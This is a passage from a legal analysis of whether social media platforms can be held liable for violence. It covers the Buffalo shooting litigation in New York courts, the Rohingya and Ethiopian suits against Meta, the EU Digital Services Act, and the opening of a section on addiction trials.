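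The case also ended before discovery, when Meta would normally have had to hand over evidence. The refugees had argued early on that the court could decide immunity after discovery, as another appeals court had allowed. Waiting might have let them obtain the records of exposure that investigators lacked. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a different case that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, so Meta could not yet appeal in that case (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A judge who rejects the Section 230 defence can now let a case continue towards trial, but the Rohingya suit had already failed.

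If the refugees ever reach a trial, the first plaintiff, Jane Doe, may have the weaker claim. Soldiers tortured her father in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online, so it would be hard to show that Facebook's ranking system affected what happened to her. Jane Doe 2's injuries date from 2017, when Facebook had millions of users in the country, but she would still need evidence about the people who attacked her village.

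These differences could also make it hard to try the 10,000 claims together. All of them raise the question of whether engagement ranking can lead to ethnic violence, but whether it led to a particular attack would have to be decided separately for each one. The proposed class includes both refugees whose neighbours joined the attackers after months of reading such posts and refugees whose villages were burned by soldiers acting on orders, and the first group would have a much better claim.

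## The Buffalo shooting: when a gunman's choice breaks the causal chain

In November 2026 New York's highest court addressed causation, a question the judges in the Rohingya case never reached. Survivors and bereaved families had sued social media companies over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The court dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because it considered the gunman's crime too extraordinary for the companies to be legally responsible. But it was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it decided what they could have foreseen without any evidence of what they did foresee.

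### The attack and the gunman's online life

On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old from the mostly white town of Conklin, New York, drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black part of Buffalo. He fired about 60 shots from a semiautomatic rifle, killing ten Black people and wounding three others. *Jury selection to begin in federal hate crimes trial* (Tang, 2026) reports that he apologised to a white employee after shooting him in the leg. He had planned the attack for months and believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that somebody is deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants and people of colour.

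Gendron pleaded guilty to murder in state court and is serving life without parole. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that he said at a 2023 hearing that he had trusted what he found online and had "acted out of hate". In late November 2026, a federal court was still choosing a jury for a second trial, which could end in a death sentence.

An October 2022 report by New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, traced the Buffalo gunman's radicalisation mainly to 4chan, an anonymous message board with very little moderation, which he began visiting in May 2020. There he saw a clip of the 2019 shootings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which killed 51 people. He kept a diary of his plans on a private server on Discord, a chat service, and streamed the shooting live on Twitch, which Amazon owns. Twitch cut the stream within two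 minutes of the first shots, but copies spread to other sites.

4chan has no personalised feed. A thread rises to the top for everyone when somebody replies to it. The Attorney General's findings are therefore of limited help to plaintiffs suing Meta or Google over engagement ranking, who would have to show what those companies' feeds added to what Gendron read on 4chan.

### Two theories of the companies' fault

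The families and survivors brought four suits, the first in May 2023, according to Manatt's *Communications Decency Act Does Not Bar Claims Against Social Media Companies*. They sued the platforms the gunman had used, his parents and several other parties. Their claims against the platforms were negligence, unjust enrichment, and strict product liability for both defective design and failure to warn users of the danger.

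The plaintiffs' first theory was that recommendation algorithms radicalised the gunman by giving him a steady supply of racist and violent material until he wanted to kill Black people.

Their second theory was that the platforms' addictive design made him dangerous, regardless of what he saw there. They blamed autoplay videos, endless feeds, nighttime notifications, weak parental controls and obstacles to closing an account. These features allegedly kept the teenager online at all hours, isolated him and left him more susceptible to violent ideas. In his diary he complained at two in the morning that he could not put his phone down, and called himself "a literal addict".

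The plaintiffs needed the second theory because they had conceded that the First Amendment protects the racist material itself, and that Section 230 prevents them from suing merely because other people's posts motivated the killer. A claim about addiction might avoid both obstacles, since a company can stop sending notifications at night without looking at anyone's posts.

In March 2024 the trial judge, Paula Feroleto, refused to dismiss the suits, though she acknowledged that the Section 230 defence might eventually succeed. The companies appealed.

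### "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose"

In July 2025, three of five judges in the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, sided with the companies in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Justice Lindley wrote for the majority that the complaints were entirely about racist content, whatever the plaintiffs called them. He saw no relevant difference from *M.P. v. Meta*, the suit over the Charleston church murders, in which Section 230 had protected Facebook.

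The plaintiffs asked Lindley to follow *Anderson v. TikTok* instead and treat a recommendation as the company's own speech. He answered that this would not help them, because Section 230 protects the company if a recommended post remains somebody else's speech, and the First Amendment protects the company under *Moody v. NetChoice* if the recommendation turns the post into its own speech. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour.

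The First Amendment half of the argument is weaker. The justices in *Moody* did not consider feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". Lindley thought this exception irrelevant because the plaintiffs had alleged that the companies chose material to maximise Gendron's engagement. But a system maximises engagement largely by predicting from a user's past behaviour what will hold his attention, so the plaintiffs seem to have described a feed very close to the kind the justices did not consider.

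Justice Nowak, dissenting with Justice Bannister, objected that *Moody*, which concerned state laws forcing platforms to carry posts they wanted to remove, was very different from a private suit over a defective product. He added that if the First Amendment barred every tort claim involving expression, nobody could sue a manufacturer for failing to print a warning, or a doctor for failing to explain the risks of an operation. Lindley's opinion does not go quite that far, but it offers no clear way to distinguish those claims from this one.

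Lindley wrote in the majority opinion that the plaintiffs could not plausibly allege that Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. This is surely right, but it establishes only that the racist material was a but-for cause. The platforms' design could have been one too. If autoplay and notifications kept him online while he absorbed that material, he might not have killed anyone without them. The test is whether he would have become a killer if the same posts had been available on platforms without those features. He might well have, given how much time he spent on 4chan, but a judge cannot tell from a complaint.

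In their brief to the highest court, the plaintiffs' lawyers made the related argument that even if content is part of the causal chain, the duties behind the claims do not treat the companies as publishers (Gupta Wessler, 2026). This argument fits the duty-based test the Ninth Circuit applied to the Rohingya claims, and it is a good answer to the immunity defence, at least for features such as notifications.

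Lindley also wrote that the plaintiffs would lose on causation even if they had based their suits only on addiction, because Gendron's crimes were not foreseeable in the normal course of events and therefore broke the causal chain. The other addiction suits the plaintiffs cited concerned psychological harm to users, whereas here an addicted user had harmed other people.

### The platform as a defective product

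Nowak thought social media platforms are products, and that the plaintiffs could sue over them as they might over a dangerous machine. The companies argued that a product must be tangible. Nowak pointed out that the American Law Institute's Restatement also covers intangible things if the way people distribute and use them is similar enough to the way they distribute and use tangible products. New York judges consider who controls a product's design, how standardised it is, and who is best placed to know about its dangers. These factors all favour treating a platform as a product, because the company alone writes the software, supplies it to every user and holds the data on how it affects them.

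He also said the companies could have made their products safer by verifying ages, letting users limit their own time, giving feeds an end, stopping night-time notifications and making accounts easier to delete. He thought the companies' actual design choices resembled the Snapchat speed filter, which encouraged people to drive fast regardless of what their friends posted.

Nowak described the platforms as "uniform for all users", which is in some tension with his objection that they show some people puppies and others "white nationalist vitriol". Both descriptions are accurate, since the same software produces different feeds. However, the uniform features are the ones least connected with murder. An alert at two in the morning can easily keep a teenager awake, but much more is needed to explain why he drove to Buffalo with a rifle. The personalised feed has a much clearer connection with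 the killings, but a claim about the feed is hard to separate from the posts in it. Nowak accepted that even autoplay and endless feeds at least tangentially involve other people's content, and he needed *Anderson*'s reading of Section 230 to preserve those parts of the claim.

### The highest court's decision

The plaintiffs appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, which listed the case for argument on 15 September 2026. The questions before it included whether social media platforms are products, according to the court's *Case Issue Statements* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute submitted a brief proposing a middle position, in which Section 230 would protect recommendations unless the platform contributed materially to the alleged illegality in some way beyond amplification. Section 230 would not protect design decisions that a court can separate from publishing.

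The judges largely avoided these questions. On 23 November they upheld the dismissal four to three, in an unsigned six-paragraph majority opinion. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, observes that the opinion cites very little and seems designed not to set an influential precedent.

The majority held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged proximate cause in their claims against Meta, Google and Reddit. In its view, even if everything in the complaints was true, the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed and run their platforms. The majority considered Gendron's crime "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", which made it a superseding cause, and thought this clear enough to decide without a jury.

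Some news reports gave a different impression. Israel National News' *New York court shields social media giants from Buffalo massacre lawsuits* (2026), for example, says the judges upheld the companies' federal protections. That is wrong for Meta, Google and Reddit, and the error matters because the US Supreme Court can review a state court's interpretation of Section 230 but generally cannot review a ruling that rests on state causation law. Matthew Bergman, who represents the family of one of the victims, said after the decision that his clients were considering their options. They probably have few in New York, although courts in other states can still disagree with the ruling.

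The majority treated Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan separately and upheld the earlier dismissal under Section 230. The plaintiffs had argued that addictive features took these services outside the statute, but their complaints did not specify what those features were. The three dissenters agreed that the claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan had to fail, because the complaints did not adequately allege that those products were addictive. (Reports differ on Snap. Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) groups it with Meta, Google and Reddit, while Peltz and Goldman do not.)

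The Attorney General had found that 4chan did the most to radicalise Gendron, and it was one of the services on which the judges agreed. A claimant can find almost nothing to call a design defect in a plain message board, however much hatred its users post. Oddly, the plaintiffs therefore had better legal arguments against companies whose part in Gendron's radicalisation was less clear.

A footnote limits the ruling on causation to "the unusual facts of this case", in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs directly. Users who sue over their own addiction can therefore still argue that the design was a proximate cause of their injuries. Goldman suspects the majority added the footnote to win the vote of Judge Caitlin Halligan, who also wrote a separate opinion.

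### Judge Halligan's reasons

Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged a wrongfully addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. She also had little doubt that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. Her doubts about foreseeability decided the outcome.

She began with the indirectness of the harm, since the platforms had allegedly harmed Gendron, who then harmed other people. Indirectness alone cannot be decisive, because New York has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), in which a car with faulty steering crossed the road and hit another vehicle. The Buffalo case differs because the person between the product and the victims chose to kill them.

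Halligan described that choice as "painstakingly planned and extraordinarily violent". Planning is good evidence that Gendron acted freely, and a free choice is the traditional reason for treating a later crime as a superseding cause. But her court had held in *Scurry v. New York City Housing Authority* (2023) that a killer's determination to murder a particular tenant does not automatically excuse a landlord who neglected the locks. Gendron also planned the attack for months, and according to the plaintiffs, the platforms were still influencing him during that time. If so, his decision was less independent of the platforms than his planning suggests.

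She knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused someone to commit a violent crime. The nearest American example may be *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which an appeals court let bereaved families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers, and it settled before trial. The Rwanda tribunal did find that some of RTLM's broadcasts had contributed substantially to killings, but those broadcasts told listeners whom to look for and where. Nobody alleged that a feed had directed Gendron to the supermarket. The lack of precedent is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out a first successful case.

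Halligan also worried about how far liability might spread. If a correlation between social media use and some kind of crime were enough for proximate cause, a company might have to pay for almost anything any of its users did. This is her best argument, but it is less effective against these plaintiffs, because they had Gendron's own diary as well as a correlation. A diarist can be wrong about his own motives, but a diary is the sort of specific evidence that the German researchers lacked.

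Finally, she noted that the plaintiffs accepted that racist content was a necessary link in the causal chain. That matters for Section 230, but it is a strange reason to call the result unforeseeable, because racist violence is much more foreseeable from a feed full of posts praising it than from one full of cat videos.

Halligan was less favourable to the companies on Section 230 than the appellate majority. She wrote that the test her court had earlier adopted, which protects a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", does little to settle whether the conduct of modern platforms counts as such a function. A majority of the court may therefore be willing to narrow the immunity in a future case where the plaintiff's injury is more direct.

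### Judge Rivera's dissent

Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit continue. She wrote that no "federal or state law requires that we slam the courthouse door". She drew on the diary, in which Gendron called himself an online "addict" and wrote that his mental health had "seriously degraded". She thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings were common enough to put the companies on notice that their allegedly defective products, and their failure to warn about them, could trigger such violence.

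Her argument about who should decide is stronger than her argument about mass shootings. In New York, the jury normally decides proximate cause, and a judge may decide it only if reasonable people could not disagree about the answer. Five of the twelve judges who heard the two appeals would have let a jury decide the question. That split makes it harder to believe that only one answer was reasonable, though it does not prove the majority wrong.

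The prevalence of mass shootings is weak evidence that the companies were on notice, because everybody in the United States knows about them. If that knowledge were enough, every company would be on notice. The plaintiffs needed evidence connecting such attacks to these companies' products.

### Rare for one user, expected among millions

An attack may be very unlikely for any particular user and still be almost certain to happen somewhere. Suppose a platform has *N* users, and its design gives each of them the same small, independent chance *p* of committing an attack that he would not otherwise have committed. Then:

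expected extra attacks = N × p

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a platform has 100 million users and raises each one's chance of committing an attack by one in 50 million, we should expect two extra attacks, and the probability of at least one is about 86%. An executive who knew these figures could not be astonished that some user had committed an attack, even though someone who knew Gendron could reasonably have been astonished that he did.

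The executive's point of view seems right for judging a design, because the company chooses it for all its users at once. The law already treats medicines this way. A manufacturer may have to warn of a serious side effect that strikes very few patients, although no individual patient is likely to suffer it.

However, almost every misuse is predictable when a product has enough users. A carmaker with 100 million vehicles on the road can be sure that a few drivers will run people over on purpose, but nobody thinks this makes it liable for murder. Similarly, any group of 100 million people is likely to include some killers, so finding two among a platform's users would not show that the platform contributed to their crimes. The calculation supports liability only if *p* is the extra risk from a defect. Nobody has measured *p* for any platform, and the experiments on feeds are far too small to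 detect it.

The Restatement also limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. The locks in *Scurry* were meant to keep out violent intruders, so a murder by an intruder was exactly the risk the landlord had neglected. Endless scrolling is dangerous mainly because it can damage a young user's sleep and mental health. Murder by that user is a different kind of harm, so the majority had a reasonable basis for rejecting the addiction theory, though it should have explained its reasoning more fully.

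The same test leads to a different result for the radicalisation theory. If showing an isolated teenager post after post in praise of racist killers is careless, that is mainly because he might imitate them, so a racist massacre is well within the risk. But this theory depends most clearly on other people's posts, so it is the one Section 230 is most likely to bar. When the plaintiffs took content out of their case to try to avoid this immunity, they also lost the best reason for thinking the attack was foreseeable.

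### What warnings would change

New York courts have accepted that earlier crimes can make a later one foreseeable. In *Nallan v. Helmsley-Spear* (1980), somebody shot a man in the lobby of a Manhattan office building that had had 107 reported crimes in the previous 21 months. None of the violent ones was known to have happened in the lobby, but the Court of Appeals held that a jury could find that the owners should have expected the danger.

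The defendant also lost in *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), which Lindley cited for his definition of a superseding act. A driver going far above the speed limit had hit a 12-year-old boy on a bicycle. The Court of Appeals upheld a verdict against the city, which had received complaints about speeding on that road and had not properly studied how to slow the traffic. The driver's recklessness did not excuse the city because it was the danger people had complained about.

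There had been warnings of an attack like Gendron's before May 2022. The Christchurch gunman called his 2019 manifesto "The Great Replacement", and the man who murdered 23 people in El Paso, Texas, later that year praised it. New Zealand's official inquiry reported in 2020 that the Christchurch gunman had named YouTube as a more important source of information and inspiration than extremist websites. Google could hardly have missed this finding, which is much better evidence that the company had notice than the general prevalence of mass shootings, although a killer's account of his own influences may be unreliable.

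Internal documents could matter even more. The table shows how different kinds of knowledge would affect the argument that an attack was too extraordinary to foresee.

| What the company knew | Does the attack still look extraordinary? | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Mass shootings are common | Yes, as a result of its product | No connection with the platform |
| An earlier killer named its platform as an influence | Less so | One man's account proves little about the design |
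| Its own research found that its feed led young men to posts praising killers, and that some had then attacked | Hardly | Section 230, and proof that the feed influenced this gunman |
| Its staff had read this user's plans | No | Whether it had a duty to act |

The third row is the most realistic route for a future claim about ranking. Facebook staff's 2016 research in Germany would not be enough, because it showed that recommendations worsened extremism, not that they led to killings. A plaintiff would need something closer to the reports the imaginary executive received after three massacres. In the Buffalo case, the judges ruled on foreseeability before the plaintiffs could ask for any such documents. That is hard to justify when the defendants had the evidence that might have changed the judges' minds.

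### The lock on the rifle

The appellate court that dismissed the plaintiffs' claims against the platforms let their claim against a gun accessory company proceed. Insurance Journal (2025) describes that claim against MEAN, a Georgia firm that made a lock for the type of rifle Gendron used. New York restricts semiautomatic rifles with detachable magazines, and the lock was supposed to make such a rifle legal by fixing a ten-round magazine in place. Gendron bought a used rifle with the lock attached, removed it and used high-capacity magazines. The plaintiffs alleged that the lock was easy to remove and that its packaging explained how.

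MEAN's and Meta's roles in the crime can explain the difference, but the violence of the crime cannot, because Gendron's decision to kill was equally deliberate in relation to both companies. The lock existed to stop people from turning a legal rifle into a more dangerous one. If it failed, a shooting with larger magazines was an obvious result. The weapon was also present at every death. Investigators can estimate how many shots Gendron could have fired without reloading if the lock had stayed on, but no comparable calculation exists for a feed.

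MEAN's part in the events was also narrower. The lock did not give Gendron a motive, and he might have attacked the supermarket with a ten-round magazine, so MEAN's strongest causal defence is that some victims would have died anyway. But a court can consider that defence victim by victim, without deciding why Gendron became a racist.

The other difference is that the claims against the platforms involve speech. Section 230 is no obstacle to the case against MEAN, which concerns a metal product and how the company sold it. The gun industry's immunity has an exception for companies that knowingly break the law, but Section 230 has no similar exception for a company that knows its feed is dangerous.

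The nearest equivalent on a platform would be a safety feature that the company advertised but knew did not work, such as an age check that any child could pass. A claimant could challenge that without mentioning any post. But an age check is meant mainly to protect the children it screens, so the people in the supermarket would still have to explain why it should also have protected them.

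## The Ethiopian case in Kenya: suing Meta outside the United States

Neither Section 230 nor New York's rules on foreseeability bind a judge in Nairobi. In December 2022 two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, an organisation that defends Kenya's constitution, petitioned the High Court there over hatred on Facebook during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia (November 2020 to November 2022). The father of one of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, was killed three weeks after Facebook users began calling for violence against him. Few claims against a platform involve such a clear sequence of events, but four years later the case has not reached trial.

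### The professor and the posts

Meareg Amare Abrha was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in Ethiopia's Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook users accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party whose forces were fighting the government. According to *Meta sued for £2bn over Ethiopia hate speech revealed by Bureau* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2022), his son reported two posts that included the professor's photo, one of which identified his neighbourhood. *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026) adds that other users quickly denied the accusations, but a post the next day encouraged readers to "drink his blood". *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes how some commenters complained that the posts would only warn the professor and urged people to act quickly.

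On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead outside his house. Abrham says he had reported the posts as soon as he learned of them and kept reporting them. According to his account in Amnesty International's *Kenya*, Facebook replied that the posts violated its standards eight days after the killing and more than three weeks after the family's first report. If these dates are right, Facebook had known of the posts for about two weeks when the professor died.

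The other Ethiopian petitioner, Fisseha Tekle, worked for Amnesty International, investigating abuses by all sides in the war. Facebook users falsely called him a TPLF agent and threatened to kill him. He lives in Kenya and says he cannot safely return home. His claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the threats themselves harmed him, so he does not have to explain why a killer acted.

### What the petitioners want

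Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private companies as well as the state, and people can go to the High Court over a violated or threatened right. The petitioners cite eleven articles of the constitution. The table gives their main claims, as the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) summarises them, and the conduct each claim depends on.

| Right | What Meta allegedly did | Moderation or ranking? |
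|---|---|---|
| Life (Article 26) | Failed to remove incitement, which led to deaths | Moderation |
| Equality (27) | Treated users in Africa worse than users elsewhere | Mainly moderation |
| Dignity and security (28, 29) | Recommended hatred and incitement to users in Kenya | Ranking |
| Privacy (31) | Left up posts that exposed private details | Moderation |
| Limits on free expression (33) | Allowed incitement and profited from giving it priority | Both |
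| Consumer safety (46) | Failed to protect users from dangerous posts | Moderation |

The right-to-life claim therefore rests on the failure to remove posts, while the claims about ranking mostly concern what people in Kenya saw. Abrham and Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, also allege publicly that the algorithm promoted the posts about Abrham's father for weeks, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). If they can prove this, ranking might also support the right-to-life claim.

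The petitioners want a formal apology, enough moderators for East and Southern Africa, and a ranking system that stops promoting viral hatred and demotes death threats and posts that reveal where people live. They also want a fund for victims of hatred and violence incited on Facebook. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) puts the provisional sums at 250 billion Kenyan shillings for harm from ordinary posts and 50 billion for harm from sponsored ones, about $2.4 billion in all.

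These remedies require different amounts of proof. Judges could order changes to the ranking because it threatens users' rights, without finding that it caused a death. Compensation for Abrham requires proof about one killing. The fund is much harder to justify because its size should depend on how much violence Facebook added across a whole population, and even the German researchers could not establish that reliably.

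The petitioners make an unusually specific request about ranking. They want Meta to start with the emergency measures that Facebook adopted after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Unlike many claimants, they can therefore point to a safer design that the company has already used. Those measures might not have protected the professor, however, because software can demote a death threat only if it can recognise one in the language the post is written in.

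### Why a Kenyan court took the case

Meta asked the court to strike out the petition. It argued that it was a Delaware company with no staff or infrastructure in Kenya, that the events had happened in Ethiopia, and that Kenya's constitution did not apply abroad. It also argued that the dispute was about Facebook's terms of service, which require such cases to be heard in California. Meta could have invoked Section 230 there, as it could against the Rohingya refugees.

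On 3 April 2025 Justice L.N. Mugambi rejected these arguments. He held that the High Court could consider whether the acts or omissions of moderators in Kenya had affected human rights in other countries. The moderators had worked in Nairobi for a contractor called Sama, reviewing Facebook posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa, including Ethiopia. Mugambi also refused to treat the case as a contractual dispute. He explained this only briefly, but the petitioners had a good argument for it. They were not complaining that Meta had broken its terms, and contract law would not give them the changes they wanted.

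Mugambi certified that the petition raised substantial questions of law and referred it to the Chief Justice, who must assign an odd number of judges, at least three, to hear it. One certified question is how far the court's jurisdiction extends when a digital decision made in Kenya affects rights elsewhere, so the new bench may reconsider some of what he decided. Kenyan judges strike out a petition only when it is plainly hopeless, so his ruling is little indication of whether this one will succeed.

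Mugambi's reasoning applies better to the claims about moderation than to those about ranking, because people in Nairobi reviewed posts but engineers elsewhere designed the feed. The petitioners had also argued that the system recommends posts to Kenyan users and that Meta sells advertising in Kenya. Those facts would give the court a firmer basis for examining the ranking, but he did not rely on them.

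Basing jurisdiction on where moderators work also discourages companies from hiring them close to the people they are meant to protect, because doing so makes the companies easier to sue. Sama stopped reviewing Facebook posts in March 2023, three months after the petitioners filed their case, and Meta cited this as a reason it had too little connection with Kenya. Jurisdiction based on a platform's users and advertising would avoid this problem.

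### The appeal

According to Amnesty International, Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal as soon as Mugambi had ruled. Foxglove's co-director, Martha Dark, told Goldberg in October 2026 that the dispute over jurisdiction was before the Court of Appeal and that she expected a decision "any day now". The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on Meta's objection to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add. As of early December, nobody appears to have reported the result of that hearing, a decision on the appeal or the names of the judges who will hear the petition.

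Kenyan courts have already rejected similar arguments in two cases about the moderators' own treatment. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes a 2022 suit by former moderator Daniel Motaung over working conditions and a 2023 suit by 183 moderators over the loss of their jobs. In the 2023 case, an employment judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer". The Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue in September 2024. Meta then planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, but a judge refused to suspend the 2023 case in the meantime (Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*).

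These rulings make Meta's appeal look weak, particularly its argument that it has no real presence in Kenya. But the Court of Appeal could distinguish the cases because the moderators worked in Nairobi and say they were harmed there, while the professor died in Ethiopia.

### One victim instead of a campaign

Abrham has to explain the behaviour of only a small group of men, whereas a claimant trying to show that Facebook contributed to the killing of the Rohingya has to explain the behaviour of thousands of soldiers and civilians. The men who killed his father needed a reason to do it and a way to find him, and the posts contained both. Abrham's reports are also much better evidence of what the company knew than the general warnings it received about Myanmar, because they concerned this man and these posts. New York's highest court called the Buffalo shooting too extraordinary to foresee,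 but a judge could hardly say that of his father's killing, which Facebook users had openly demanded.

The short interval supports a claim of causation but does not prove it. RTLM began broadcasting about Daniel Kabaka only weeks before he was killed, but the Rwanda tribunal wanted proof that his killers had been listening.

Abrham may have the evidence that was missing in Rwanda. He says the perpetrators defended the killing by quoting what they had seen on Facebook. If a witness confirms this, or Meta's records show that the posts were shown to the killers' accounts, the petitioners will have a strong case that the posts contributed to it. They also only have to meet the civil standard of proof.

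Even then, the killers might have used the posts to justify a killing they had already decided on. The Ethiopian government had declared a state of emergency the day before the professor died, as Tigrayan forces advanced, and many people in Amhara regarded Tigrayans as enemies. The killers may have known him from the university or the neighbourhood. Amnesty International Canada's *Kenya* reports that regional police seized the family's home, so the family also faced hostility outside Facebook.

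### Removing the posts and ranking them

Even if the posts led to the killing, the petitioners must connect them to something Meta did or failed to do. For the moderation claim, they need to show that Facebook should have removed the posts sooner and that doing so would probably have saved the professor. Facebook came close to conceding the first point when it accepted that the posts broke its rules. The second depends on when the killers saw the posts, because removal could not have kept his address from people who had already read it.

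For a claim about ranking, the petitioners need to show that the system delivered the posts to the killers, or to someone who directed them, and that a safer feed would not have done so. The table shows how the answers could differ.

| How the killers came to act | Would prompt removal have saved him? | Did ranking contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| They saw a post within hours, on a page they followed closely | Probably not | Probably not |
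| They saw a post within hours because the system promoted it | Probably not | Probably |
| They saw a post in the third week because the system still promoted it | Probably | Probably |
| They found a post in the third week by visiting the page | Probably | Probably not |
| They had already decided to kill him and knew where he lived | No | No |

Ranking probably matters most in a post's first hours or days, because feeds tend to favour new posts, while a failure to act on reports matters only later. The two claims therefore complement each other, and evidence that weakens one may strengthen the other.

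There is much less public evidence about ranking than about moderation. The posts went viral, and people who defended the professor may have helped spread them, since their objections also counted as engagement. But in Ethiopia, Facebook had already stopped boosting posts likely to be widely reshared, so its system may have promoted such accusations less there than in other countries. The change is also evidence that the company knew the boost was dangerous there.

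Failure to remove a post is normally an omission, but here it may have resulted from a policy. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its engagement measure. If internal documents show that this policy applied to the posts about the professor, the company's failure to remove them will look more like a deliberate choice.

Meta can win on causation without proving who or what caused the killing, if the judges are unsure whether the killers saw the posts or whether they would have killed the victim anyway. But Meta controls the records of who saw which posts, so the judges would have good reason to be sceptical if it relied on gaps in the evidence that it refused to fill.

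### Meta's reply

So far, Meta has mainly disputed the court's power to hear the case rather than explained how it handled Abrham's reports. It has previously said that it employs staff with local knowledge and is improving its ability to catch harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It also says it treats Ethiopia as a high priority, even though less than 10% of the population uses Facebook.

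Dark replies that at the time of the killing Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, who covered three of the country's 86 languages. The Nairobi moderators could review posts in Amharic, the main language of Bahir Dar, so the number of languages is less damaging to Meta than it sounds. But their ability to review Amharic posts also makes it harder for Meta to explain why the family waited more than three weeks for an answer. One of the local organisations that Meta relied on to flag dangerous posts called the company "extremely slow" to respond, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

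The low number of Facebook users in Ethiopia is also a weak defence, because a man with no account can act on an address that a friend found on the platform. In December 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, cited experts who said Ethiopians used Facebook to share news of the conflict because the country's media barely covered the affected areas.

### Europe's duty to reduce risks

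European regulators can act against a dangerous ranking system without proving that it caused a death. The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and X. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks their services create in the EU at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights and public security. They must also consider how their recommender systems affect these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing those systems. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

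If a platform's tests show that its feed gives unusual prominence to posts that accuse named people of treason and reveal where they live, the Commission could penalise the company for ignoring that risk, even if nobody had yet attacked those people. This approach suits rare harms, where proof about an individual case is hardest to find.

Enforcement has so far focused more on children and compulsive use than on violence. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender system, broke the law. It has also made preliminary findings against Meta over risks to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Meta's US Settlement on Child Safety Means for Europe*. The companies can contest these findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

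The Commission's investigation of X is more relevant to violence. The Commission opened it in December 2023, partly over illegal content that spread after Hamas attacked Israel, and in January 2026 extended it to the risks of X's recommender systems. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data, but the fine did not concern ranking.

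The Act may give victims better evidence. Large platforms must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, so outsiders may eventually measure how much ranking contributes to those risks. Reports like Abrham's would also matter more in Europe than under Section 230, because under European law a hosting company can lose its immunity if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly.

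But the duty to reduce risks guarantees neither safety nor compensation. A company can take every reasonable precaution and still show somebody the post that leads to a murder. As under Germany's NetzDG, the fines do not go to victims. Article 54 allows users to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, but they must prove the causal link under the applicable law, which is again the problem of specific causation.

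The Act also would not have protected the professor, because the assessments it requires cover only risks in the EU. A Tigrayan in Berlin who received similar threats could complain to a regulator, but Meta could make its feed safer in Europe without changing it in Ethiopia.

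## Addiction trials and chatbot lawsuits: fewer links between company and victim

New York's highest court limited its Buffalo ruling on causation to cases in which a platform harms a user who then harms somebody else. That limit leaves out the addiction cases, in which users sue over their own injuries and no killer comes between the company and the victim. One such claim reached a jury in 2026. Other plaintiffs are suing chatbot companies over words the companies' own models produced, so their claims do not rest on what other users posted. Comparing both kinds of case with the suits over violence helps to show whether the intervening killer or the reliance on other users' posts is the greater obstacle for plaintiffs.

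### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. said the design of YouTube and Instagram had addicted her to both at an early age. Her lawyers say hers was the first American social media addiction case to reach a jury (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026).

Judge Carolyn Kuhl had to separate the platforms' design from the posts on them. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that she admitted expert evidence on causation if it focused on design. She later refused to end the case before trial. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2026) held that Meta could argue that content had injured K.G.M., but that K.G.M. had evidence that features drawing her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor in the injury. Kuhl added that courts had repeatedly refused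 to grant immunity merely because a claim would not have arisen without someone else's content. The appellate majority in the Buffalo case came close to using that rejected test when it argued that cat videos would not have turned the gunman into a murderer.

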